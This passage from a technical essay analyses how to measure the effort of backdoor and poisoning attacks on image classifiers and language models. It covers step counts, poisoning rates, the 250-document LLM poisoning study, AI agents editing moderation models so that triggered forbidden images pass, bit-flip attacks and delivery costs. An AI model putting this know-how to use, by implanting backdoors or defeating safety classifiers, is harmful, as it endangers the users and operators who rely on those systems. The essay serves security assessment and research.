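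Even when added up correctly, the sum is a poor measure of what a particular attacker achieves. The four scores overlap heavily, and F1 is calculated from two of the others. They also average over all types of sign. Suppose a backdoor makes the network read every stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign but doesn't affect other signs. Stop signs make up 270 of the 12,630 test images, so accuracy would fall by about two percentage points and the damage would rise from 0.22 to roughly 0.3 out of 4. An attack that makes a car run every stickered stop sign would therefore add little to the score, while one that causes harmless confusion between many signs could score close to the maximum.

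### What an accuracy of 0.06 means

After the attack, the classifier's accuracy was 0.06. If the backdoor had sent every triggered image to label 10, the 660 images out of 12,630 that belong to label 10 would still have counted as correct. Accuracy would then have been 0.052, which rounds to 0.05. An accuracy that rounds to 0.06 requires between 35 and 160 more correct answers.

The other scores allow a closer check. If the averages weighted each class by its frequency, average recall would equal accuracy. Schröder and Breier report an average recall of 0.02 and an accuracy of 0.06, so their averages must weight every class equally. The table compares their scores with those of some simple outcomes on the full test set. It uses the common convention that precision is zero for a class the network never predicts.

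| Outcome | Accuracy | Average precision | Average recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported for the poisoned data | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Every image gets label 10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| The same, except that 50 yield signs are labelled correctly | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Every image gets the label "50 km/h" | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Labels drawn evenly at random | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

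The third row reproduces all four reported scores. In that outcome, 11,920 of the 11,970 images from other classes get label 10, an attack success rate of 99.6 per cent. The reported accuracy therefore fits a backdoor that worked almost every time, rather than labels drawn evenly at random. Most of the remaining correct answers would come from signs that already belonged to the target class.

We still can't tell from the scores whether the attacker got the label they wanted. Labeling every image "50 km/h" would also give an accuracy of 0.06, because that class has 750 test images. A few correct answers in other classes could make the other scores match too, as the yield signs do for label 10. The attack success rate for label 10 would show whether the attack worked, but Schröder and Breier don't report it.

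The reported figures also leave out the poisoned network's accuracy on clean images. The 0.94 comes from the original network on the original data, and the 0.06 from the poisoned network on poisoned data. A ruined network that assigned label 10 to almost every image, with or without a trigger, would produce the same 0.06, and the owner would reject it at the first check. An assessor needs to know that the poisoned network met the accuracy condition before treating the 21 steps as the effort a backdoor takes.

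### What the count leaves out

*RMF* lists only the four example steps, and Schröder and Breier don't say which attribute each belongs to. A reader who repeats the count and gets a different total can't tell whether the attack is different or the same work has just been divided differently. Huo and Wolter list only two steps for clean-label poisoning. They weren't trying to measure effort, and their list omits a stage, but the two step counts for the same kind of attack still differ by a factor of ten.

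Because the list is missing, we also can't tell how much effort it took to force label 10. The 5 specificity steps have no baseline for comparison, because the case study covers only a specific label and not a random one. Schröder and Breier write that they executed two different attacks on the network, but they publish a count for only one and give none for an untargeted attack.

If an untargeted attack needed the same 10 knowledge steps and 6 goal steps, it would take at least 16 steps in total, so accepting any wrong label could save at most 5 steps, or 24 per cent. It might save none or even add steps, since spreading the errors over many labels can take extra work. The published figures aren't enough to narrow this range.

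Judging by the toolbox, choosing the label may take very little effort. The user sets the number of images to poison, the labels to attack and the target label as parameters, so changing the target from 10 to 14 means changing one number. If the five specificity steps include more than that, they probably describe how the attack works internally, and a person who runs the finished software doesn't have to carry them out.

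### An illustrative pair of lists

The following made-up example shows how much the step count depends on the way an assessor divides up the work. An attacker who can add labelled photographs to a training set wants the network to misread stop signs that have a yellow square on them. In the targeted version the network must answer "speed limit", and in the untargeted version any wrong answer will do. The attacker changes the labels in both versions, so neither needs a proxy classifier.

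| Step | Targeted version | Untargeted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out which classes the network uses | The same |
| 2 | Collect photographs of stop signs | The same |
| 3 | Choose a trigger | The same |
| 4 | Choose the wrong label | Choose a rule for drawing wrong labels |
| 5 | Add the trigger to the photographs | The same |
| 6 | Give every photograph the chosen label | Draw a wrong label for each photograph |
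| 7 | Get the photographs into the training set | The same |
| 8 | Put the trigger on a real stop sign | The same |

Each version has eight steps. An assessor could reasonably object that step 4 of the untargeted version shouldn't count, because an attacker who doesn't care about the label has nothing to choose there. Another could object that step 6 of the untargeted version should count as two steps, removing the true label from the list and drawing from the labels that remain. The untargeted version would have seven steps if only the first objection were accepted and nine if only the second were, which changes which version has fewer steps.

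| Way of counting | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| As listed | 8 | 8 |
| Merge steps 2, 5 and 6 into "prepare the photographs" | 6 | 6 |
| Count step 4 only if the attacker needs a particular label | 8 | 7 |
| Split step 6 of the untargeted version in two | 8 | 9 |

The attacker does the same things in every row. An assessor can find a list that supports their expectation, whether they expect chosen labels to take a lot of effort or only a little.

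The shared steps cause a further problem. Let $c$ be the number of steps the two versions have in common, and let $t$ and $u$ be the steps particular to the targeted and untargeted versions. The difference between the totals is $t-u$, whatever the value of $c$. The ratio is

$$\frac{c+t}{c+u},$$

and this does depend on $c$. In the third row of the table, $c=6$, $t=2$ and $u=1$, so the targeted attack has 14 per cent more steps. If the assessor splits each shared step into three, the totals become 20 and 19, a difference of 5 per cent. If the assessor merges the six shared steps into two, the totals are 4 and 3, a difference of 33 per cent.

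A statement such as "the targeted attack takes 14 per cent more steps" therefore means little without the list of steps. Reporting which steps differ is more useful, because a reader can then judge whether choosing a label is a serious obstacle or takes only a moment's thought.

### Making a count repeatable

Under a related standard, which ISO quotes, measurements should produce "comparable and reproducible results". For step counts to do so, an assessor must decide several things in advance that the traffic-sign case leaves open.

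The starting point matters most, because it determines how much work the attacker can skip. An attacker who writes the clean-label attack from scratch has to implement the optimisation and train a proxy classifier, while one who downloads the toolbox only has to supply the images and settings. The assessor should write down the attacker's initial software, data, knowledge and access, and use the same starting point for every attack. The assessor should define the end point just as carefully, stating whether the network must output a named label or any wrong label, on which images, with what success rate and at what clean accuracy. For the list above, a suitable end point would be a network that passes the owner's accuracy check and misreads at least 90 per cent of new stop signs with the square, in the way the attacker wants.

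A comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks should also keep the method the same. CUBA, which is untargeted, requires a second network and control over training. Comparing it with a simple attack that forces the output "speed limit" by relabelling photographs would make the untargeted goal look harder to achieve, when most of the extra steps would come from the choice of method.

One workable rule is to count an action as a step if it can fail separately and produces something that a later step needs. Collecting photographs counts, since the attacker may find too few, but opening the image editor doesn't, because nobody would record it as a separate failure. The rule leaves room for judgement, so two assessors should apply it separately to the same description and report both counts, even if one gets 8 and the other 13.

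The record should show which steps depend on others, because a total alone doesn't show which steps can be done at the same time. In the example, one person can collect photographs while another finds out which classes the network uses. The longest chain of dependent steps has five: find the classes, choose the label, relabel the photographs, get them into the training set and present the trigger on the road. A lone attacker still has to do all eight steps, but a team may be able to finish in five stages. The record should also show alternatives. If the attacker can either photograph signs or download pictures of them, only one of those options should count toward the total.

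Failed attempts are easy to leave out of the count, since papers usually describe the version of an attack that worked. Gu and colleagues had to change their training settings before some of the digit attacks succeeded, and Turner and colleagues' first clean-label attempts mostly failed. Suppose the attacker in the example submits photographs three times before enough stop signs are misread, going through steps 5 to 7 each time. The attack still has 8 different steps, but the attacker has carried out 14. Reporting both numbers would show this repeated work. The totals could also differ between the two goals when the lists of steps do not, because an attacker who needs one particular label may have to try more often than one who accepts any error.

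Schröder and Breier acknowledge that they have no other case to compare with their own. They say that once researchers measure more attacks in the same way, it will be possible to compare how easily an attacker can carry them out and how much damage they do for the effort. More cases would certainly help, and an untargeted attack on the same traffic-sign network would be the obvious next one. But other researchers can't use the same method until they have the full list of 21 steps and the rule that produced it. Even then, they would be comparing numbers of sub-goals, and would still need to find out how much time, data and access each one takes.

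## Measuring data, access, computing and money

Attacks with the same number of steps can take very different amounts of effort. An eight-step attack could take an afternoon with an image editor, or a year if one step is getting hired by the company that trains the network. An assessor therefore has to record the training examples, computer time, money and attacker's hours that each step uses. The assessor also has to record separately what the attacker must be able to reach, such as the file that holds the finished weights, because a bigger budget doesn't always buy access.

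The best unit depends on where the attacker interferes.

| Point of entry | Main unit | Access to record | Less useful unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Number of poisoned samples, with the size of the training set | Whether the attacker can add examples, alter existing ones or change labels | Processor-hours, since the victim does the training |
| Training process | Processor-hours, with the processor named | Which code and settings the attacker can change | Poisoning rate, since software can add the trigger to any number of images |
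| Finished weights | Money and computing per attempt, with the number of attempts | Permission to change the weights before the victim uses them | Number of poisoned samples, which may be zero |
| Running machine | Number of bits flipped | A program on the same machine and knowledge of its memory | Anything to do with training data |

As the traffic-sign case showed, minutes are a poor unit for computing unless the record includes which machine was used and whose work the minutes cover. The number of forward passes (runs of the network on a single input) is easier to compare across machines, though a pass through a bigger network takes more computation. The attacker's own hours need a separate entry, because a program that runs unattended for two hours may take only five minutes of a person's time. Prices need a date and a list of what they include.

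### Poisoning rates and absolute counts

Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack poisoned 75 images, or 0.15 per cent of CIFAR-10's training set. The same attack on a collection of 400 million images would take 600,000 poisoned images if success depends on the share of images poisoned, but only 75 if it depends on the number. An assessor can't tell which estimate is right from the CIFAR-10 experiment, because its training set had only one size.

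Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that the results of poisoning and backdoor attacks are highly sensitive to the test setup, and that researchers had tested methods with identical objectives under inconsistent conditions. The size of the training set is easy to overlook, because two experiments with the same poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent can use very different numbers of images.

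In Tajalli and colleagues' comparison, a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent means 150 images each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 300 for Tiny ImageNet, and fewer than 30 for Imagenette, which has about 9,500 training images. BadNets, Narcissus and Grond all did worst on Imagenette, where the attacker had only a tenth as many poisoned images as on Tiny ImageNet. Narcissus recovered there at a rate of 5 per cent, or roughly 470 images. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Imagenette is a harder target.

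A count of poisoned examples can also mislead, because 75 poisoned images are a tiny fraction of 400 million but three quarters of a training set of 100. Image classifiers also usually train on each poisoned image many times, whereas a large language model trains on much of its text only once or a few times. The record should give the count, the size of the training set, the number of examples in the target class and the number of passes through the training set, so that readers can work out any rate.

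### The 250-document study

Manoj and Blum's theorem implies that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, but it covers only two-class problems under ideal conditions. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar holds for large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Davies and Gal (2025), in a summary with the same title, describe the work as a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and their own research group, OATML.

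The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, using more text for larger models. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They then ran the models on 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the phrase, and measured the perplexity of the output, which is high when a text is hard to predict. As few as 250 documents were enough for both the smallest and the largest models. Anthropic reports that with 500 documents, the results for most models fell within each other's error bars.

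If each poisoned document had 1,000 tokens, 250 of them would make up about 0.004 per cent of the smallest training set and 0.0001 per cent of the largest. If poisoned documents always had to make up 0.004 per cent of the training set, an attack on the largest model would need more than 10,000 of them. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

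Gibberish is an undemanding goal because any nonsense will do, so it is closer to "any wrong label" than to "speed limit". Expert Insights' *It's Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* quotes Anthropic as unsure whether the trend continues in larger models, or whether it holds for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant. The study is evidence that the number of poisoned samples needed may stay nearly constant as the clean data grow, but an assessor would be mistaken to enter 250 as the number for a different backdoor.

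Later experiments have needed even fewer examples, including one from July 2026 that reportedly used ten. That experiment altered a finished model and did not vary the amount of pretraining text, so it doesn't replicate the study. A replication would have to train models of several sizes from scratch, which is expensive. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the largest model took about $6 \times 13\text{ billion} \times 260\text{ billion} \approx 2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. An A100, a processor widely used for AI, would need about 45,000 hours for this at 40 per cent of its top speed. At an assumed hire price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $90,000.

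The attacker pays none of the training cost, because the victim is training the model anyway. An attacker who wanted to test the attack first on a model of the same size would have to pay that cost, but could skip the test if they trusted the published result.

### The price of reaching a web-scale dataset

Poisoned documents have no effect until somebody trains on them, so the attacker also has to get them into a training set. Many of the largest image collections are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures separately. Whoever controls an address at the time of the download controls that example. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) studied two weaknesses of this kind in ten popular datasets, and put the price of poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, at 60 US dollars.

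The 0.01 per cent amounts to about 40,000 images, at a price of 0.15 cents each. That is more than 500 times as many images as Turner and colleagues used in their attack on CIFAR-10, although their 75 images made up a larger share of the training data, 0.15 per cent.

The $60 is a historical estimate. It depended on which addresses were for sale at the time, and the researchers have since supplied patches that let the most popular download tool check whether a file has changed. It also covers only getting the images into the dataset. A trainer might still filter them out, or the model might not learn the backdoor. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind when they wrote. Expert Insights adds that large developers often curate their data, which makes it harder for an attacker to place documents in their training sets than in that of a small custom model.

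### Backdoors edited into finished models

An attacker who changes a network's weights directly may need no poisoned samples. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an early attack of this kind, which made networks give triggered inputs a chosen wrong label without much loss of performance on other inputs. An assessor can't compare every backdoor by poisoning rate, because the rate for this attack is zero even though the attacker still needs a copy of the weights, the skill to edit them and a way to deliver the edited version to a victim.

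By 2026, AI systems could supply much of the skill a backdoor attack requires. In weight-space programming, a language model reads another network's weights and edits them to produce a described behaviour. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to put backdoors into vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. Three of these were moderation models that judge whether an image is safe. The trigger was a pixel change too faint for a person to see.

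| Moderation model | Editing agent | Cost of agent | Minutes | Forward passes | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Opus | $22.52 | 132 | 3,611 | 23,757 |
| LlavaGuard | Mythos | $8.34 | 30 | 0 | Run blocked |
| QwenGuard | Opus | $15.07 | 122 | 3,116 | 712,463 |
| QwenGuard | Mythos | $18.95 | 142 | 3,354 | 859,668 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Opus | $9.80 | 58 | 2,202 | 632,831 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Mythos | $29.12 | 125 | 3,617 | 13,829 |

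In the five completed runs, the backdoored models rated triggered images as safe 93 to 100 per cent of the time. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most two percentage points. Anthropic's safety filters stopped the sixth run, which still cost $8.34. The six runs cost $103.80 in total, or $20.76 per working backdoor. The completed runs alone cost an average of $19.09.

The number of weights changed, shown in the last column, is a bad measure of effort. The run that changed the fewest weights was the most expensive, and the cheapest run changed 46 times as many. The dollar figures include only the list price of using the agent. They exclude the A100 it ran on, the researchers' time and the software they built around it. At $2 an hour, the A100 would add less than $5 to the longest run.

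The moderation results can't distinguish attacks that produce a chosen label from attacks that produce any wrong label, because an image that the filter should reject has only one wrong rating, "safe". A second set of attacks allows that distinction. Dabholkar and colleagues had the agent edit two models that answer questions about documents, at a cost of $10 and $21, so that a triggered page always produced the answer "1337". One model gave exactly that answer every time. The other did so on only 78 per cent of a collection of scanned receipts, and most of the failures were on tall, narrow ones. It gave a corrupted version of "1337" on the rest, so an attacker who wanted only a wrong answer would have succeeded every time.

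*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) reports an even lower cost. DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive model, edited three small language models over 18 sessions to insert backdoors. Each run cost $1.74 and took 16.5 minutes. The backdoors had a success rate of 99.2 per cent on the kind of text DeepSeek Flash had worked with and 97.6 per cent on a different kind.

Effort can also be measured by the number of neurons edited and examples used. In a Microsoft demonstration, *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) backdoored language models that act as agents, writing commands that software carries out. They edited seven neurons in a model with 8 billion weights, using 23 examples, and the model then produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8 per cent of tests that included the trigger. The amount of data mattered more on a larger model.

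| Model | Neurons edited | Examples | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7 |

An assessor who quoted "23 examples" without naming the model and the success rate could be badly wrong, because 23 examples are plenty for an attacker who needs 80 per cent success on the first model but too few on the second. The attack took modest computing on both models, using forward passes and a few hundred small training updates to the edited neurons.

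Fine-tuning a finished model is also cheap. Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at the software company Semgrep. The attack cost under $100 and took about an hour, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) reports that ten malicious examples were enough to make the model run remote code. This figure is weaker evidence than the price because it is second-hand, from a site that summarises other outlets' news.

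Others have reported similar amounts of work. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* reports a backdoor that took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that one person needed one processor and 14 minutes to a few hours for each model. The models inserted the malicious code every time they had to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

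These prices all assume that the attacker can change the weights. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) explicitly assumes that the adversary can do this before anyone distributes or deploys the network, but it doesn't assume that a public interface gives this access. Anyone can edit their own copy of an open-weight model, but that doesn't let them edit the copy that a particular company runs.

### Developing, repeating and delivering an attack

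Claude Code, an AI programming agent, found the central idea of Microsoft's attack in February 2026. Zeng and colleagues then spent months working it out formally, testing it on several models and building defences, and published in November. A criminal would have needed less time, because an attack doesn't require defences. But developing the attack clearly took far more effort than running a few hundred training updates. Dabholkar and colleagues likewise had to build an isolated workspace, editing tools, instructions and a scoring server before they could start their first $9.80 run.

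Development is a one-off cost, and publication can spare later attackers much of it. For an attacker who makes a fresh backdoored model for each of $n$ victims, the average cost per victim is roughly

$$\frac{D}{n}+\frac{R}{p}+\frac{V}{q},$$

where $D$ is the cost of development, $R$ the cost of one attempt to make the model, $p$ the chance that the attempt works, $V$ the cost of one attempt to get a victim to use it, and $q$ the chance that this attempt works. Dabholkar and colleagues' moderation runs give a value for the middle term, $20.76. If development cost $50,000 (an invented figure), the first two terms would come to about $50,021 for a single victim but $71 each for a thousand.

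If each delivery attempt costs $5 and one in a thousand works, the last term is $5,000, which is 240 times the cost of making the model. The $5 and the one-in-a-thousand rate are also invented, because nobody has good figures for either. Reported success rates don't help, since they measure how the network responds to a triggered input once somebody is using it. Some also exclude certain attempts to make the model. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, for example, assesses behaviour only for edited models that load properly. The cost per working backdoor has to include the failed edits too.

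$q$ is hard to measure because there is little evidence on delivery. The unsigned account *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up* describes a backdoored dataset that its author put on Hugging Face, a large public library of models and datasets. Placing it there apparently took little more than an upload. The dataset had 2,400 downloads and stayed up from October 2025 until the author reported it in April 2026. The author doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on it, so the number of victims could be zero or in the hundreds. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model, but also that no one has a reliable way to detect such tampering. Delivery may be hard, attackers may not have tried, or nobody may have noticed.

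The formula also assumes that the attacker can keep trying with the same chance of success. Someone who uploads models under new names may be able to, but an employee caught tampering with a company's files gets no second attempt. $V/q$ is then the wrong calculation, and the record should instead give the chance of success on a single try, if anyone can estimate it.

### A worked record sheet

Suppose a company runs ShieldGemma 2 on its own servers to screen the pictures people upload to its website. An attacker wants to get forbidden pictures through. The figures for editing the model come from Dabholkar and colleagues' cheapest run. The company, its rules and the attacker's working time are invented.

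| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Goal | Forbidden pictures with the trigger are to be rated "safe", a label fixed at implanting |
| End point | Success on at least 98% of such pictures, with clean accuracy within two points of the original |
| Starting point | A published method, working software and an account with an AI provider |
| Development | Not counted, because the attacker reuses existing software |
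| Data | No poisoned samples; 100 ordinary images for testing the edits |
| Computing | 2,202 forward passes; 58 minutes on one A100 |
| Money | $9.80 for the AI agent and about $2 for the processor |
| Attacker's time | Half a day |
| Access needed to edit a copy | None beyond a public download |
| Access needed to deliver it | Permission to replace the model on the company's servers, which four engineers have; a second engineer must approve each change |
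| Access needed to use it | An ordinary user account on the website |
| Attempts | One run to edit the model; probably only one chance to deliver it |

The attack as recorded costs less than $12, but only four engineers can carry it out, and each needs a colleague to approve the change. For one of them, $12 and half a day may fairly describe the work, though they also risk dismissal or prison. An outsider would first have to break into the company's systems, bribe an engineer or get a job there. The sheet doesn't yet include the steps, time and money this would add, so the assessor should fill in a separate sheet for the outsider. Recording $12 as the price for everyone would make the company look as easy for an outsider to attack as for one of these engineers.

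The outsider could also publish the edited model on a public site under a name close to the original and wait. The delivery entry then becomes "a free account", and nothing on the sheet looks difficult. But the attack depends on this company downloading that copy, which it may never do if it already has the genuine model. This matters much less to an attacker who would accept any victim, so the delivery entry should also name the victim or state that any victim will do.

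## Testing whether a chosen label costs more than any wrong label

Researchers usually expect targeted attacks, which force a chosen label, to be harder than non-targeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. This expectation comes from research on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) calls non-targeted attacks easier because they leave more options for redirecting the output. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) adds that targeted attacks need larger changes to the image and succeed less often.

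A photograph of a stop sign might need a change of size 2 for a network to classify it as a speed-limit sign and a change of size 5 to classify it as a warning sign. An untargeted attack, which accepts either error, needs only the smaller change, but the attacker has to find out which label that is. According to Yuan and colleagues, one common way is to run several targeted attacks and keep the result with the smallest change. With ten classes, trying every wrong label takes nine runs, so the untargeted attack changes the image less but uses more computing.

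The expectation that a chosen label takes more effort than any wrong label may not hold for backdoors, because a backdoor attacker changes the network. Labeling a photograph "warning" takes no more work than labeling it "speed limit", but only experiments can show whether the network learns both labels equally easily.

### What logic settles

An attack that forces "speed limit" on stop signs also meets the untargeted goal on them, which limits effort as well as success rates. Let $E_t$ be the least effort needed to give a certain share of these signs the label $t$, and let $E_{\text{any}}$ be the least effort needed to give the same share any wrong label. If both attacks must preserve the same clean accuracy, then

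$$E_{\text{any}} \le \min_{t \ne \text{stop}} E_t.$$

An attacker who accepts any error can use the cheapest targeted attack, and may have other methods as well.

A backdoor attack can succeed much more often when the attacker is free to pick the easiest label. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, planted backdoors in a CIFAR-10 network by changing about 150 weights, and repeated the attack for each target class. It succeeded 99.20 per cent of the time with class 0 as the target and 80.82 per cent with class 6. An attacker who accepts any wrong label could choose class 0. Moving the trigger from the bottom right to the top left raised the success rate for class 6 to 96.41 per cent, so the extra effort of targeting that class was mostly the work of trying another position.

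The inequality allows a tie, and it applies only to inputs outside the target class. An all-to-one backdoor leaves inputs from the target class correctly labelled, so with ten equally common classes its untargeted success rate cannot exceed 90 per cent. To cause errors on the target class as well, the attacker has to teach the network a second wrong label and when to use it.

The argument also fails if the attacker has to spread the errors across classes, as in CUBA. A backdoor that labels every stop sign as a speed-limit sign doesn't do that, and spreading the errors could take more effort than forcing a single label.

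Nobody knows the least effort needed for either a targeted or an untargeted attack. A published attack shows only that a certain amount of effort is enough. If a published untargeted attack takes more effort than a targeted one that also meets the untargeted goal, the untargeted attack used more effort than it needed.

### What random answers score

If a trigger makes a network with $K$ classes choose labels uniformly at random, its success rate is $(K-1)/K$ when any wrong label counts, the same as for random training labels, but only $1/K$ when the attacker needs one particular wrong label.

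| Number of classes | Any wrong label | One chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 43 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Both figures in each row describe the same network and the same attack, so the gap between them doesn't measure a difference in effort. The high untargeted rate is still a success for an attacker who wants cars to miss stop signs, but that attacker only had to stop the network from recognising the sign, not make it give a particular wrong label.

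With ten classes, the untargeted formula gives the same 90 per cent for a flawless all-to-one backdoor, where the attacker fully controls the label.

An assessor can also correct for the errors an honest network makes on the same triggered images. If $s$ is the backdoored network's success rate and $b$ the honest network's, the attack has achieved a share

$$g = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

of the improvement that was possible. For Gu and colleagues' random-label attack on traffic signs, with rates of 98.7 and 18 per cent, $g$ is 98.4 per cent.

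### Both goals under one method

*BadBone* comes close to a controlled comparison because it uses almost the same procedure to produce a chosen label as to produce any wrong label. It attacks visual prompt learning, in which a user adapts a large pre-trained network to a new task without changing its weights. Instead, the user learns a visual prompt, such as a border of pixels to add to each image. The attacker supplies the pre-trained network.

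The attack alternates between learning a prompt, as the victim would, and fine-tuning the network on 5,000 triggered images, 5,000 clean ones and a sample of the original training data. The trigger is a white square 10 pixels wide on an image 224 pixels wide. The targeted and untargeted versions differ only in how they label the triggered images. For CIFAR-10, the targeted version labels them all "automobile", while the untargeted version gives each one the label of the next class.

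The table shows the results for a ResNet50, with the honest network's rate in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Targeted success | $g$ | Untargeted success | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.66 (12.44) | 98.5 | 94.88 (49.20) | 89.9 |
| House numbers | 99.19 (22.96) | 98.9 | 97.30 (42.51) | 95.3 |
| Satellite images | 96.92 (10.68) | 96.6 | 95.52 (25.16) | 94.0 |

The targeted version did better on all three tasks, contrary to the usual expectation, but the values of $g$ probably exaggerate its lead. With a prompt, the honest ResNet50 classified only 51.58 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so nearly all of its 49.20 per cent error rate came from ordinary mistakes. The untargeted attack's fine-tuning also taught the network the task, which raised clean accuracy to 91.92 per cent. An honest network fine-tuned on the same clean images would be a better baseline,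 but *BadBone* doesn't include one. Using the backdoored network's own error rate on clean images, 8.08 per cent, as the baseline instead raises the untargeted $g$ on CIFAR-10 from 89.9 to 94.4 per cent.

The choice of labels probably explains the remaining gap. The "untargeted" attack uses next-class labels, which makes it an all-to-all backdoor in which any wrong label counts as a success. To learn those labels, the network has to recognise the cat as well as the square, whereas the square is enough for "automobile".

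The ranking of the targeted and next-label networks depends on whether automobiles are counted. The targeted network labelled at least 98.5 per cent of triggered images from the other nine classes "automobile", so by the inclusion argument it would have suited an attacker who wanted errors on those classes. Over all ten classes, it would cause errors on only about 90 per cent of images, assuming that triggered automobiles kept their correct label, and the next-label network would do better.

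The labelling rule made a bigger difference than whether the attack aimed for a chosen label or any wrong label. On a ResNet18, next-class labels caused errors on 92.38 per cent of triggered images and random wrong labels on 65.06 per cent, compared with 50.88 per cent for a network without a backdoor. Anyone who tested only random labels would have concluded that causing any error is much harder than forcing the label "automobile".

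The targeted version also worked better when the attacker's data differed from the victim's. When the attacker built the backdoor with 2,000 triggered images from STL-10, a similar photograph collection, and the victim used CIFAR-10, the targeted success rate was 97.64 per cent and the untargeted rate was 74.74 per cent. This fits the explanation, since a white square looks the same in both collections, while objects such as cats and lorries look different.

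*BadBone* compares the two goals' success rates at the same budget, so it doesn't show the least effort each goal needs. The targeted attack on a ResNet18 took about 11.5 hours on an A100, and the untargeted one should take about as long because only the labels change. A smaller budget might have been enough, as 1,000 triggered images already gave the targeted attack a success rate of 98.60 per cent. Using 10,000 lowered the rates to 91.44 per cent for the targeted attack and 81.04 per cent for the untargeted one. An experiment at a single budget could therefore test one attack near the budget where it works best and the other well above that point.

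### Counting flipped bits

The effort of an attack on a running machine can be measured more simply, by counting flipped bits. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and flipping one can change the weight slightly or enormously. In the usual 32-bit format, one flip can turn 0.75 into 0.875, 1.5, −0.75 or about $2.5 \times 10^{38}$. Many networks are quantised, which means they store weights as small integers, often of 8 bits. This limits how much a single flip can change a weight.

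*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced an untargeted attack on quantised networks. The attack finds the bit in each layer with the strongest effect on the loss, tries flipping each one, and keeps the flip that raises the loss most. It repeats this until the network is no better than guessing. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) adapted the search to lower the loss for a chosen wrong label instead. Neither attack uses a trigger, so neither is strictly a backdoor.

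The attack in *TBT*, Targeted Bit Trojan, identifies the neurons that most affect the target class and designs a trigger that makes them respond strongly. It then adjusts the weights that connect those neurons to the target class. The number of bit flips is the number of bits that differ between the old weights and the new ones.

| Attack | Goal | Trigger | Network | Flips | Success (%) | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
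|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-Flip Attack | Any wrong label | No | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 28 | – | 10.27 |
| T-BFA | Every input to one chosen class | No | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 100 | 10 |
| T-BFA, stealthy | One class to a chosen class | No | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 12.2 | 99.3 | 88.3 |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | Every triggered input to one chosen class | Yes | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 199 | 93.89 | 82.03 |
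| Bit-Flip Attack | Any wrong label | No | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 13 | – | 0.1 |
| T-BFA | Every input to one chosen class | No | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 32.6 | 99.78 | 0.23 |

All of these networks use 8-bit weights, and fractional counts are averages over several runs. On CIFAR-10, forcing every image into a chosen class took four bit flips, while the untargeted attack took 28 to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Forcing every image into one class also reduces accuracy to that level, because exactly a tenth of the images belong to that class. The four flips therefore achieve both goals, which shows that the untargeted search was inefficient.

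One possible reason is that the targeted search pushes every image towards the same output, so a single flip can help with all of them. The untargeted search pushes images away from ten true classes, so a flip that helps with cat images may do little for images of lorries.

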